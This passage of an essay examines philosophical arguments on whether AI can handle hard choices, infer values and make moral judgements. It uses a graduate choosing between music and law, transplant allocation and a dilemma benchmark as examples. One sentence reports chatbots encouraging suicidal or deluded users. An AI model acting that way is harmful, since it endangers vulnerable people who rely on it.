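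Wang instead proposes using many sets of weights, one for each reasonable way of trading off the objectives. The program ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher under every set. In this table, which uses invented figures, the graduate may reasonably give artistic satisfaction any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and security gets the rest.

| Option | Artistic satisfaction | Security | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 |
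|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Law | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Law with a small raise | 4 | 8.2 | 6.52 | 6.1 | 5.68 |
| Law for ten hours a week | 7 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

The ten-hour job ranks above music under every weight, so the program recommends it, whereas the Pareto method would have eliminated neither. Law with the raise also ranks above law without it under every weight. But whether music ranks above law depends on the weight, with or without the raise, so the program leaves those pairs unranked and reports a hard choice. It therefore reproduces every step of the small-improvement argument.

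Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial ordering. This is ordinary mathematics, so it doesn't fall under Goodman's claim that AI can't handle a problem that nobody can state mathematically. The small-improvement argument therefore counts against systems that reduce everything to one number, not against machines in general. We couldn't tell from the gaps in the ranking whether the program had found parity, incomparability or vagueness, since all three would produce the same gaps.

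Someone also has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the range were only 0.495 to 0.505, the small raise would put law ahead of music. Goodman makes a similar point about fairness. Developers of a hiring algorithm might want its scores to be equally accurate for men and women, and also want good candidates of both sexes to get the same average score, but in general they can't have both. Goodman regards the competing definitions of fairness as on a par, and argues that only people can commit to one of them.

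Once a program has found a hard choice, it can defer to a person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice itself. Deferring suits the graduate, who has had months to think, and it also suits policy. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They reported deaths, regional inequality and transport distances separately and left policymakers to decide among the rules that no other rule beat. But a self-driving car that handed every hard trade-off between safety and speed to its passenger would be dangerous and useless.

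### What a model can infer about values

A system that can't ask the graduate what he values might try to infer it, but Queloz argues that values are harder to infer than facts. Facts support one another, so a model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, and a false report will eventually conflict with other information the model has. Values often conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. The graduate can be right that he ought to use his talent and right that he ought to support his family, even if he can't do both. If he takes the law job, he still had good reason to pursue music and may reasonably regret giving it up. A model therefore can't fill gaps or correct errors in its information about values by looking for the most consistent set.

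This shows that a model needs more evidence to learn people's values, but not that it can't learn them. People's values aren't random, so if the graduate has turned down well-paid work three times to keep playing the cello, a model has good evidence that music matters to him.

Queloz has a second argument that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If a model correctly lists everything the graduate considers relevant and recommends music, he still has to decide whether to act on the recommendation. Even if he always obeyed the model, he would have to decide when and how to carry out its advice. Queloz concludes that nobody else can make the final judgement of what matters most to the graduate. But this is equally true of advice from a friend or from careers office staff, who can certainly make judgements. The argument therefore limits what an adviser can do for someone else, but doesn't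 show that a model can't make judgements.

### Moral knowledge in the emergency room

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that machines lack something more basic, the moral knowledge that such decisions require. In DeVita's example, a large road accident sends more injured people to a hospital than the doctors can treat at once. The doctors have to combine medical facts, such as each patient's injuries and medication, with moral considerations, including what they owe to each patient, and keep revising their judgements as the situation changes. DeVita thinks this mixture is "too complex to compute". In this account, people learn to handle it through years of living with others, which teaches them how actions affect people and gives them empathy. Machines lack the moral knowledge because they have no such experience.

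DeVita considers the objection that data on human judgements would be enough. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg propose a system that uses such data to decide who gets a donated kidney. They would survey people about which features of patients matter, such as age or time on the waiting list, remove features that reflect bias, and combine the results with ethical rules. DeVita replies that good doctors sometimes rightly depart from rules and past practice. People's judgements about what is right may also be wrong, and there is no agreed way to weigh age against waiting time.

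The last two replies also apply to doctors, who have no agreed weights either and learned partly from other people's judgements. The first reply is stronger against a program with rigid rules than against language models, which can adjust their answers to unusual details. DeVita also cites cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal or deluded users. These failures are serious, but they don't show that every future system would fail the same way.

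The claim about social experience is harder to assess. DeVita describes how people acquire moral knowledge, but that doesn't show it's the only way to acquire it. A fair test would give a system and experienced doctors the same unfamiliar emergencies and ask other doctors to assess the decisions without knowing who made them. If the system did as well, DeVita could still say that it had no concern for the patients, but that would be Smith's objection rather than one about missing knowledge.

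### How models handle dilemmas

Existing tests mostly measure the quality of a model's advice. Queloz mentions an experiment in which people rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the professional ethicist who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times*. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a dealer whose family has sold toxic pesticides for three generations must decide whether to switch to safer methods, against the wishes of his father, the farmers and his competitors. Each model said what it would do and why. Two other models matched the answer to prepared actions and counted how many prepared points it covered about consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility. GPT-5.1 scored highest in every category of values.

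A high score means a model mentioned much of what the annotators thought relevant. It doesn't show that the model can tell a hard choice from an easy one, because a model could cover every point and still recommend one action with unjustified confidence. Wang notes that advanced models can say that a choice is hard and explain why, but found no study showing that they distinguish hard choices from ties or from uncertainty.

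Researchers could try the small-improvement test on a model by asking it many times to choose between music and law, then repeating the question with the raise added. Suppose it selects law 50% of the time before the raise and 51% afterwards. It might be treating the careers as on a par, or it might have a slight preference that the random draws mostly hide. Wang argues that choice behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

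### Whether a programmed tie-breaker could be a commitment

Suppose the designers of the career program add a rule for hard choices. The program picks at random between law and music, gets music, and from then on accepts only weights for artistic satisfaction between 0.55 and 0.6. With these weights it would turn down law even with the small raise. A year later it compares a place in a better orchestra (8 for satisfaction, 4 for security) with a teaching post (5 and 7). Under the original weights this would have been another hard choice, but now the orchestra scores higher under every permitted weight.

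The random pick has done much of what Chang says a commitment does. It settled a choice that the program's evaluations had left open, and it gave the program a basis for a later decision. It also isn't too binding, since the program would still leave music for the ten-hour law job. If a human commitment has no prior reason behind it either, randomness can't be the only difference between the pick and a commitment.

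Chang would say that the program has not put itself behind music. Wang's more specific objection is that resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes the agent's own aims. Programs can already modify their objectives to a limited extent, but Wang points out that they do so within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Picking at random also weakens the agent's connection to the outcome, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. The designers could meet part of Wang's objection by replacing the random pick with a procedure that looks for new considerations and revises the weights in response, but they would still have written that procedure. Wang doubts that letting machines revise their own aims is worth the risk, because they may do so in ways nobody wants.

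So it seems possible to program the behaviour that goes with commitment, and the dispute is about whether a program that behaves this way is really committed. That hardly matters for the graduate, though. Kozlovski says it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells people what to do in hard choices, but objects that people who used it would give up the power to shape who they are. This is a better reason to leave the choice to the graduate than the claim that machines can't commit. Even if the program could commit itself to music, its commitment wouldn't give him a reason to join the orchestra, just as a friend's love of the cello wouldn't.
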